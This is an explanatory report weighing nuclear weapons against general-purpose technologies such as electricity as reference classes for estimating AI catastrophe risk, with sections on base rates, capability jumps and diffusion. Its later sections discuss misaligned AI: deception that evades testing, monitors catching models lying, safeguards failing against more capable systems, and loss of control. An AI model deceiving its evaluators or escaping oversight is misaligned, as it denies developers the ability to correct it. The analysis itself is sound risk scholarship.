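# Nuclear weapons and general-purpose technologies as rival reference classes for AI risk

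## What are the two reference classes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no predecessor whose full effects are known, so people who want to estimate how dangerous it is tend to start from an older technology. Two comparisons are common. Some people compare AI to nuclear weapons, which matter because of the destruction they could cause. Others compare it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which spread through the economy over decades and did many smaller kinds of good and harm along the way. These comparisons can lead to very different estimates, even among people who agree about what AI systems can do.

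The two reference classes lead to different starting estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons sees that the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but has had standoffs and false alarms that could have ended otherwise, and asks how long this luck is likely to last. Their first estimate may be several per cent or much higher, and they will want strong reasons to lower it. Someone who compares AI to the dynamo, the generator that brought electric power to factories, sees more than a century of fires, electrocutions and ruined trades, but nothing that wiped out a continent's population, so they start close to zero and want strong reasons to go higher.

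A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to predict it from their record. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 3 dams out of 60 burst, the base rate is 5%. *Tail risk* is the chance of outcomes far worse than the typical one, which can look fine even when the tail is terrible. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes this point about nuclear weapons, which endangered civilization while ordinary life carried on, and expects AI to follow the same pattern, with predictable everyday effects and a very bad tail.

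In this report, a *catastrophe* is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run a large forecasting tournament on such risks, explains the threshold in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament asked about human extinction separately. Ten percent of the people now alive is more than 800 million, while the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population at the time. Someone who takes "catastrophe" to mean a wrecked power grid or a hundred thousand deaths may seem to disagree with a forecaster whose views they share.

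### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different base rates. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an invented patient, John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures apply to Smith, and the figures alone don't settle which one he should use to decide whether to go.

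The obvious fix is to look up statistics for consumptive English people. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this approach, advising people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. This works well enough for a life insurer with millions of customers but badly for AI, because the narrowest class is AI itself, whose record is short and incomplete. Any wider class includes cases that differ from AI in some respect, and somebody will think that difference is the one that matters. AI is software, a product of private companies, an invention with military uses, and possibly the first thing people have built that could outthink them. Each description suggests a different list of precedents.

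Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem troubles nearly everyone, not only people who hold that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek goes through the main accounts of probability, including the view that it is a person's degree of belief, and concludes that each one either meets its own version of the problem or avoids it by offering no guidance on what to believe. A forecaster who says "3% is simply how confident I am" therefore still has to explain why the figure is 3% and not 30%, and any informative explanation will appeal to cases that the forecaster takes to be similar.

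Hájek partly resolves this problem by treating conditional probability (the chance of one thing *given* another) as the basic notion. The chance of catastrophe given that AI resembles nuclear weapons and the chance given that it resembles electricity are then different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but a person who has to place a bet or write a law still needs to know which one to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

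### What belongs in each class

A *general-purpose technology* is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. These criteria come from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper by the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call them pervasiveness, inherent potential for technical improvement, and innovational complementarities. The last means that improvements in the technology and in its applications encourage each other. For example, a better electric motor makes it worthwhile for a toolmaker to redesign its machines, and the redesigned machines increase the demand for better motors.

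Lists of general-purpose technologies vary, with up to perhaps two dozen members. The examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include steam engines and the internet, but also the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, which are ways of organizing work and knowledge, so the class has no sharp boundary. Economists drew up its criteria to explain growth, not to assess danger, and they identify members after the growth has happened. A technology that had wrecked the economy early on would have had little chance of making the list, so a clean record in this class is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

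A *weapon-like technology* is one whose chief significance is the scale of destruction it makes possible. Strictly defined, the class has one member, nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons have killed many people, but not on that scale. Biological weapons might, though they have rarely been used in war. A forecaster can include both to get a slightly larger class, but it will be less strictly defined. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that scholars who draw lessons from the early atomic age worry about this "n=1 problem", because history happened only once and nobody can rerun it to find out which parts were luck.

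One technology can meet both definitions, since one concerns economic breadth and the other concerns destruction. But a forecaster can count technologies in the general-purpose class and only years in the nuclear class, because it contains a single weapon.

### Estimating what has never happened

Nuclear weapons have not caused a catastrophe in the sense above, and hardly anyone would blame one on electricity or computing. If that is right, the simple base rate is zero for both classes. But zero is a poor forecast, just as a driver's first year without a crash doesn't show that crashing is impossible.

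The traditional fix is the *rule of succession*. If an event happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a new rocket has flown eight times without failing, its chance of failing next time is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. With one failure in eight flights, the chance would be 20%. This is the same as adding one successful flight and one failed flight to the record, then taking the fraction that failed.

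Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, explains where the formula comes from. The forecaster assumes that the trials are independent and share an unknown chance *p* of the event, and starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any data. After *n* trials without the event, the forecaster weights each value of *p* in proportion to (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* trials if that value were the true one. The average of *p* under these weights is 1/(*n* + 2).

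The uniform prior is a strong assumption, and with few trials it largely determines the result. If we score two dozen general-purpose technologies as clean, the rule gives a probability of 1/26, about 4%, that the next one will not be, whereas if we score one weapon-like technology as clean, it gives 1/3. The rule would give the same 1/3 for any single invention with a clean record, so the figure reflects nothing specific to the bomb.

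Laplace, who gave the rule its classic form, faced a version of this complaint. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Later writers mocked him, but *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) points out that Laplace knew the rule was wrong for anyone who understands why the sun rises. It suits someone who knows only the tally. Haldane, a biologist, proposed reserving part of the starting probability for the hypothesis that the pattern has no exceptions, which the uniform prior gives no weight at all. If a forecaster reserves half, the same two dozen clean cases lower the 4% to about 0.15%.

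The uniform prior also gives any unprecedented event a 1/2 chance on the first trial. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving on when AI might match human abilities across the board, lets the forecaster choose that chance instead. In the simplest version, a forecaster who starts at 1% gets an estimate of 1/(100 + *n*) after *n* trials without the event. That is about 0.8% after two dozen technologies and 1% after one, so the two classes give almost the same estimate. But the forecaster now has to defend the 1%, and Davidson defends such starting values partly with reference classes, so the choice of reference class returns at an earlier step.

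Counting years is also a problem because the answer changes with how finely one divides time, as Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* shows with an example about earthquakes. Suppose a fault has been quiet for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 1/3 chance of a quake in the next decade. A colleague who treats the same decade as ten yearly trials multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21. This comes to 11/21, so the chance of a quake is 10/21, or about 48%. Anyone who estimates a rate from the single case of nuclear weapons also has to choose a unit of time, and needs either a reason for the choice or a method that doesn't depend on it.

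### Three uses of a comparison

People also compare AI with older technologies for purposes mostly unrelated to rates. A comparison can help to estimate a probability, understand a mechanism, or borrow a policy, and it can work well for one of these but badly for another. Estimating a probability is the most demanding because it requires a number of cases that resemble AI in whatever drives the outcome. A single case is enough to understand a mechanism, provided that the same causal process works the same way in both technologies. A policy transfers only if the feature it relies on exists in both. For example, inspectors can look for uranium because it is rare and radioactive, but software can be copied onto a laptop.

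Hatz's review is the best guide to how scholars use the nuclear comparison. It covers 43 works on the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of this literature often object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Hatz replies that much of the work doesn't depend on the two being closely similar, and describes three functions the comparison can serve even if they aren't.

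The nuclear comparison supplies useful concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The comparison also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to lock in the American lead. An AI plan with the same flaw could well be rejected too. The comparison can be instructive even where it fits badly. Scholars who asked whether AI needs a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials, learned a good deal from why a copy would struggle. The comparison also widens the range of policies that people will discuss. Serious officials once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear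 work to an international body, which makes equally drastic ideas for AI harder to dismiss.

Hatz searched for works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain and excluded those that made no recommendations for AI, so it is not surprising that the comparison appears useful in the sampled works. The review is more informative in showing that none of the three functions produces a base rate. Many of the scholars who borrow from nuclear strategy also accept that AI is a general-purpose technology, and for that reason decline to call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race. These positions are consistent, because someone can draw on nuclear strategy to think about deterrence and still estimate risk from the record of electricity.

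LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, catalogues 55 comparisons for AI, grouped by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what its side effects are. "Nuclear weapons" and "the new electricity" are both in the group about what AI is for. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) adds several newer taxonomies. Maas holds that a comparison cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for mechanisms and policies, but less so for forecasts, where the event either happens or doesn't and forecasters should drop a comparison that keeps producing bad numbers. Forecasters can't get a number from most of the 55, such as parrots, mirrors or aliens, because nobody can work out how often these cause catastrophes. Nuclear weapons and general-purpose technologies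 at least have histories in which forecasters can count events.

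## Why compare AI with nuclear weapons?

People who group AI with nuclear weapons mostly accept that it will also do routine work such as drafting emails and sorting invoices. They worry about its worst failures, and the strongest version of their argument has five steps.

1. A scientific advance suddenly raises the amount of destruction that a small group can cause. Nuclear fission did this in the 1940s. AI could do it by helping people to design pathogens, attack power grids or invent new weapons.
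2. A few actors have the capability first. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and today a handful of companies train the strongest AI models.
3. Rivalry drives these actors on. Each fears what the others would do with a lead, so each takes risks that it would refuse if it had no competitors.
4. One failure could be irreversible. Nobody can undo a full nuclear exchange, and people who lose control of an AI system more capable than themselves may never get it back.
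5. The worst outcomes, though rare, account for most of the expected harm, so years of uneventful use reveal little about the danger.

Past deaths can understate the risk from a technology that rarely kills anyone but could kill a great many people at once. Suppose a type of vehicle kills 100,000 people every year, while a weapon kills nobody in most years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 800 million. The weapon's expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, eight times the vehicle's. But there is a 97% chance that the weapon kills nobody in thirty years. If that happens, a regulator who compares only past deaths would ban the vehicle instead of the weapon.

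The example works only because it assumes the 1 in 1,000 probability. The fifth step gives a reason to care about the tail, but we have to estimate the tail's probability from the earlier steps: how large the gain in destructive power is, how recklessly rivals behave, and how likely a failure is to be final.

### Who makes the comparison

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree on that priority without believing that AI works like a bomb. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, nonetheless criticizes the parallel for encouraging all-or-nothing thinking. It offers nuclear winter as a better comparison, because AI is more likely to disrupt global systems through slow and uncertain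 chains of effects. This changes how the harm happens more than how bad the worst outcomes could be, since a nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions that caused it.

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang give the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They consider comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press, but reject them for understating the danger to national security. They prefer to group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which all have peaceful uses but can also kill on a huge scale.

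Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this limit with an AI race, in which they fear officials could accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival.

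Hendrycks and colleagues begin their case for irreversibility with AI that does AI research. Suppose developers make 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if research speeds up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year, and people might not be able to follow or correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed attempt to automate AI research would likely end in loss of control. They base this on how the process would work, citing the weakness of current safeguards and the danger of rehearsing the later stages, and not on a count of past cases.

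In 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks a competent security adviser might call this the most serious threat in a century. But he denies that theory alone shows AI will probably turn on people, and he thinks humanity's chances are good if it acts carefully. Someone can find the nuclear comparison apt and still consider catastrophe fairly unlikely.

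The business scholar Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers comparing AI with nuclear weapons to comparing it with electrification. The features AI shares with nuclear weapons include systemic risks, a need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Only some of these features distinguish nuclear weapons from general-purpose technologies, since investors also speculated wildly in railways and electric utilities.

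The nuclear policy scholar Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison appears to have become more prominent than some fifty others. Many people who now use it want to develop AI faster. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project because China would detect it and might attack it. Both sides draw on the same history, so people who accept the comparison can still disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it.

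### How sudden was the bomb?

The first step of the argument depends on a sudden gain in destructive power, and we can check how sudden that gain was for nuclear weapons. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology to judge whether AI might make one. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT it takes to match a kilogram of each. It assumes that progress before the bomb was exponential and calculates how long the bomb's gain would have taken at the old rate.

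The first nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It had doubled less than twice in the previous 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times with their arrival. In a rough version of the calculation, eleven doublings at the old pace of less than one every 550 years would have taken over 6,000 years. Different assumptions about the earlier trend still gave more than 3,000 years. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 it was 5 million times.

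The available cost estimates, however, give no sign that early nuclear weapons provided explosive power more cheaply than conventional explosives. AI Impacts estimated that, in 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 if bought as TNT and $5,600 as ammonium nitrate. The same power cost about $16,800 from one additional early atomic bomb, or about $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. These figures are unreliable because the conventional ones include only the explosive, and the price of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral questions the pilot just before take-off.

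For tail risk, power per kilogram matters more than cost, because it determines how much destruction one attacker can deliver at once. A large bomber of the period carried around ten tons of conventional bombs, so one aircraft with a 20-kiloton atomic bomb could deliver as much explosive power as some two thousand bombers. This jump didn't make a catastrophe possible straight away, because nine bombs could not have killed a tenth of humanity, then more than 200 million people. That became possible only after the rivalry between the superpowers had led to hydrogen bombs and years of stockpiling.

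The bomb was also exceptional among inventions. The next most interesting jump that Grace had found by early 2015 was in high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. That jump was equal to about 150 years of earlier progress. A forecaster who expects AI to jump as the bomb did is extrapolating from the most extreme case on Grace's list.

AI theorists who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have in mind a chain reaction, as Grace points out. A pile of uranium is almost inert until it contains enough fissile material, and then it quickly becomes extremely reactive. The equivalent in AI would be a system good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so its size is no evidence about whether AI has such a threshold.

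### How sudden are the gains in AI?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and declined to release it generally. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to a small group of organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. This looks like the second step of the nuclear argument, in which a few actors hold a dangerous capability before everyone else.

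In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed every time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the tests concerned exploits, which are ways of using a known software flaw to break in. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

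Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited networking software, tried Mythos Preview and got one minor flaw and four false alarms.

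The figures of seven months for AI and 7,000 years for the bomb both measure progress in units of the earlier rate, so the gap between them doesn't rule out a comparison. Explosives had barely improved for a millennium, so any real advance equaled centuries of progress at the earlier rate. AI hacking ability was already climbing steeply, so a large advance may equal only a few months. The figures show how surprising each gain was, but a predictable gain can still be dangerous. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that the model roughly fits the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, yet crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability became frightening. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities were widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

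The nuclear argument therefore doesn't require a sudden jump if AI improves faster than people can adapt to it. It then depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers often have the advantage. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they can't interrupt service or because the company that wrote the software has closed. But Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start with the tool they feared. Nobody could do that with the atomic bomb, because it doesn't help a city withstand other atomic bombs.

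There is also a large gap between hacking and killing a tenth of humanity. Engineered disease is a more plausible route, because pathogens copy themselves and a small release can grow. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the Black Death killed around half of Europe's population without being designed, and that by 2025 some AI systems without safeguards were beating experts on many virology tests. But lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to such an attack, and the Mythos results do not measure the others.

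### What the differences change

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten features that AI shares with nuclear weapons, including catastrophic risks, arms races and the danger of miscalculation. But they conclude that the differences matter more, mainly because they want to know which controls would work. A difference between the two technologies can make a nuclear policy unsuitable for AI without making an AI catastrophe any less likely.

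The most common objection to the comparison is that AI has many uses. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". Having many uses makes the average use of AI safer than the average use of a warhead. But the risk of catastrophe is the chance that at least one use goes terribly wrong, and harmless uses don't reduce that chance.

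AI's wide range of uses is a bigger problem for policies modeled on nuclear controls. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. Klyman and Piliero find no similar distinction in AI, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

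Horowitz and Kahn make the related point that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. This does affect the probability, because if they are right, coming second in AI is less of a disaster and rivals have less reason to take risks with safety. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead. People who expect such a lead will find the nuclear account of rivalry much more convincing than people who don't.

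Another objection is that software is easy to copy and needs no scarce ingredient like uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that advanced chips can play the role of uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

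Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this bottleneck will last. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips into China, Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Chips also matter more for training a leading model than for using a finished one. Once a developer has published a model, others can remove its safeguards with a small amount of cheap training.

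Easy copying is thus a serious problem for nonproliferation, which reduces risk by limiting who can obtain a technology. If an AI system can help to kill millions, copying gives more people access to that help, so it should lower the estimate of harm only if wide access benefits defenders more than attackers.

Private companies, not governments, lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Arms control is based on the assumption that the negotiating states own the weapons, so private development also complicates applying arms control policies to AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that countries should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks.

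The effect on probability is less clear. Gibbons compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the heads of AI companies, who make momentous decisions about releasing models. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. That delay gives defenders a chance to respond, but a release can also reach millions of people, any of whom might misuse it.

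AI has also had no event like the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed everyone what nuclear weapons did. Klyman and Piliero regard the later nuclear controls as a response to that destruction. AI may never provide such a clear moment. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. A rival's superintelligence couldn't be detected that way, and governments will struggle to agree on controls if they can't agree on whether a danger exists.

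AI has not yet caused mass deaths as nuclear weapons did at Hiroshima, and this affects the probability of catastrophe in two opposite ways. It is some evidence that AI is less destructive, though weak evidence if the danger lies in systems that nobody has built. But the leaders who avoided nuclear war after 1945 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A forecaster who applies their record to AI assumes that people will be equally careful with a technology that has never frightened them in the same way.

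AI also looks worse than nuclear weapons because its developers must control the system itself, which might outwit them, as well as the people who use it. Nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, as the Modern War Institute essay observes. Warheads have no aims of their own, so eighty years of nuclear history include no failures of this kind, and any rate a forecaster takes from that history leaves this risk out.

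## Why compare AI with electricity and computing?

People who compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet expect it to spread as slowly as those technologies did, which would leave time to notice problems and fix them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

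Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The journalist Derek Thompson lists some of what they count as normal: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and an early period of dangerous chaos before regulators catch up, as in meatpacking and coal mining. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do plenty of harm, but not suddenly or on the scale of a nuclear war.

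The argument for comparing AI with electricity and computing depends on separating four activities that people often lump together as AI progress. *Invention* is developing new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is turning those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads, and it can require new laws, habits and ways of running a company.

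Invention can be much faster than deployment. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improved by using data from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put a car on harder roads until it could handle easier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and harms come from deployment, so both will arrive at its slower pace. They expect early failures to serve as warnings while the technology is still in limited use, which would make a sudden catastrophe unlikely.

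They support this with about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that newer methods can fail in ways hard to foresee. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help detect cases that doctors haven't yet noticed.

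Narayanan and Kapoor present all this as the median outcome, which limits its use to forecasters. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept their account of the median. They give good reasons to expect a slow path, but they don't try to estimate how likely the other paths are, and they doubt that anyone can make a well-founded estimate.

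### The dynamo

The main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied how American factories switched to electric power. Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882, but electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards.

Factory layout was a major reason for the delay. A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts got a cleaner factory with only modest savings.

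The large gains from electricity came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order a product moved through them, but this required new buildings and a new way of working. Workers on the redesigned lines had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to find its own best arrangement by experiment.

AI could well follow the same pattern. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the owner who kept the belts. But electrification also had to wait for power stations and wiring, whereas AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people still need time to change how they work, even when a product is free and instantly available.

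A more serious problem with using the dynamo to estimate risk is that David's 40 years measure the delay before electricity made factories more productive, whereas a bare wire could kill someone on the day it was installed. Productive use of a new technology often requires many people to reorganize their work, while some kinds of harm require only the technology and a careless or malicious person.

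### How far has AI spread?

In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But most people used AI only occasionally. In the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, AI was used in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They add that trying a chatbot costs much less than buying a computer did, so counting users overstates how quickly AI was spreading.

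At both ends of that productivity range, an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. If that gain stayed the same and people used AI for 20% of their work hours, productivity would rise by 5%. The effect in 2024 was therefore small mostly because people used AI so little, and usage can change much faster than the design of a factory.

The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect faster change. Their group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they argue that the sepsis example is misleading because hospitals are unusually cautious buyers, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace. They cite studies showing that, by then, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals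 using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people started using a chatbot without waiting for their institution's approval.

This shows that individuals can adopt AI very quickly, even in careful professions. It doesn't show that institutions have handed over decisions to AI, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still ignore its answer. The surveys also count anyone who uses AI at all, which can be misleading about how much people use it, as the figures on work hours show.

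The American economy as a whole still looked ordinary in 2026. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that year, Kapoor and Narayanan note that Thompson agrees with them about jobs. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

Figures like these can't settle which reference class is right, because both camps expected them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, says both camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them. So someone who expects a sudden change around 2030 shouldn't be surprised by ordinary employment figures in 2026.

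### Why nuclear power and not nuclear weapons?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a nuclear comparison for AI accidents, but with accidents at power stations rather than with weapons. Rivalry drove the race for nuclear weapons, but there was no similar race to build power stations, since a country that runs an unsafe reactor mostly endangers its own people. Similarly, a government that lets hospitals use unreliable AI will harm its own patients first, so governments have little reason to copy a reckless neighbor. Accidents also turned the public against nuclear power in many countries and held the industry back.

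Companies sometimes do compete by cutting corners on safety. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all harmed other people this way, and regulators stopped them by making them pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach has also worked for AI in self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulation has worked less well for social media. People know whom to blame when a car hits someone, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

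The comparison with nuclear power works best for accidents that stay in one place. A reactor melts down at a single site, whereas thousands of companies can rely on the same AI model and discover the same flaw on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, but they see this mainly as a danger of letting one company become so powerful.

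They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and rivalries of its own. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but a forecaster who uses its conclusions has to add the military risk back, because armies are among the most likely to start a race like the one over nuclear weapons.

### What if the system itself is the problem?

An AI system is *misaligned* when it acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. In the standard example, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would never gain that much power. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Organizations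 give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less, so they should catch one that takes instructions too literally.

This filter works less well on a system that behaves better during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and add safeguards that don't depend on its honesty. This makes catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

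Alexander and colleagues agree that such safeguards are valuable while AI is near human level, but expect the safeguards to fail against much more capable AI. They compare the two situations to ordinary computer security and espionage. A good spam filter protects people from a bored criminal. An intelligence agency faces enemies with far greater resources, so even with good computer security, it also has to worry about whether its own employees are loyal.

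In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. This weakens the paperclip argument, which relies on organizations noticing bad behavior before they hand over more power. Their case then rests on the claim that people will limit a system's power even when it has passed its tests. Both camps recommend such limits, but the history of electricity is little help in predicting whether companies will adopt them when a competitor's less restricted system earns more money.

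### Attackers don't have to wait

The main objection to the argument from slow diffusion is that it doesn't apply to people who want to cause harm. A company that wants to use AI to process insurance claims has to buy a product, connect it to old databases, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. A criminal who wants to break into that company needs only a capable model and a target. He can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten, because he loses little when an attempt fails.

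Kapoor and Narayanan grant this in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labor market, but that their view of misuse depends on the offense-defense balance and on how well society prepares. A forecaster who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity therefore needs a separate reason to think that deliberate attacks will remain limited.

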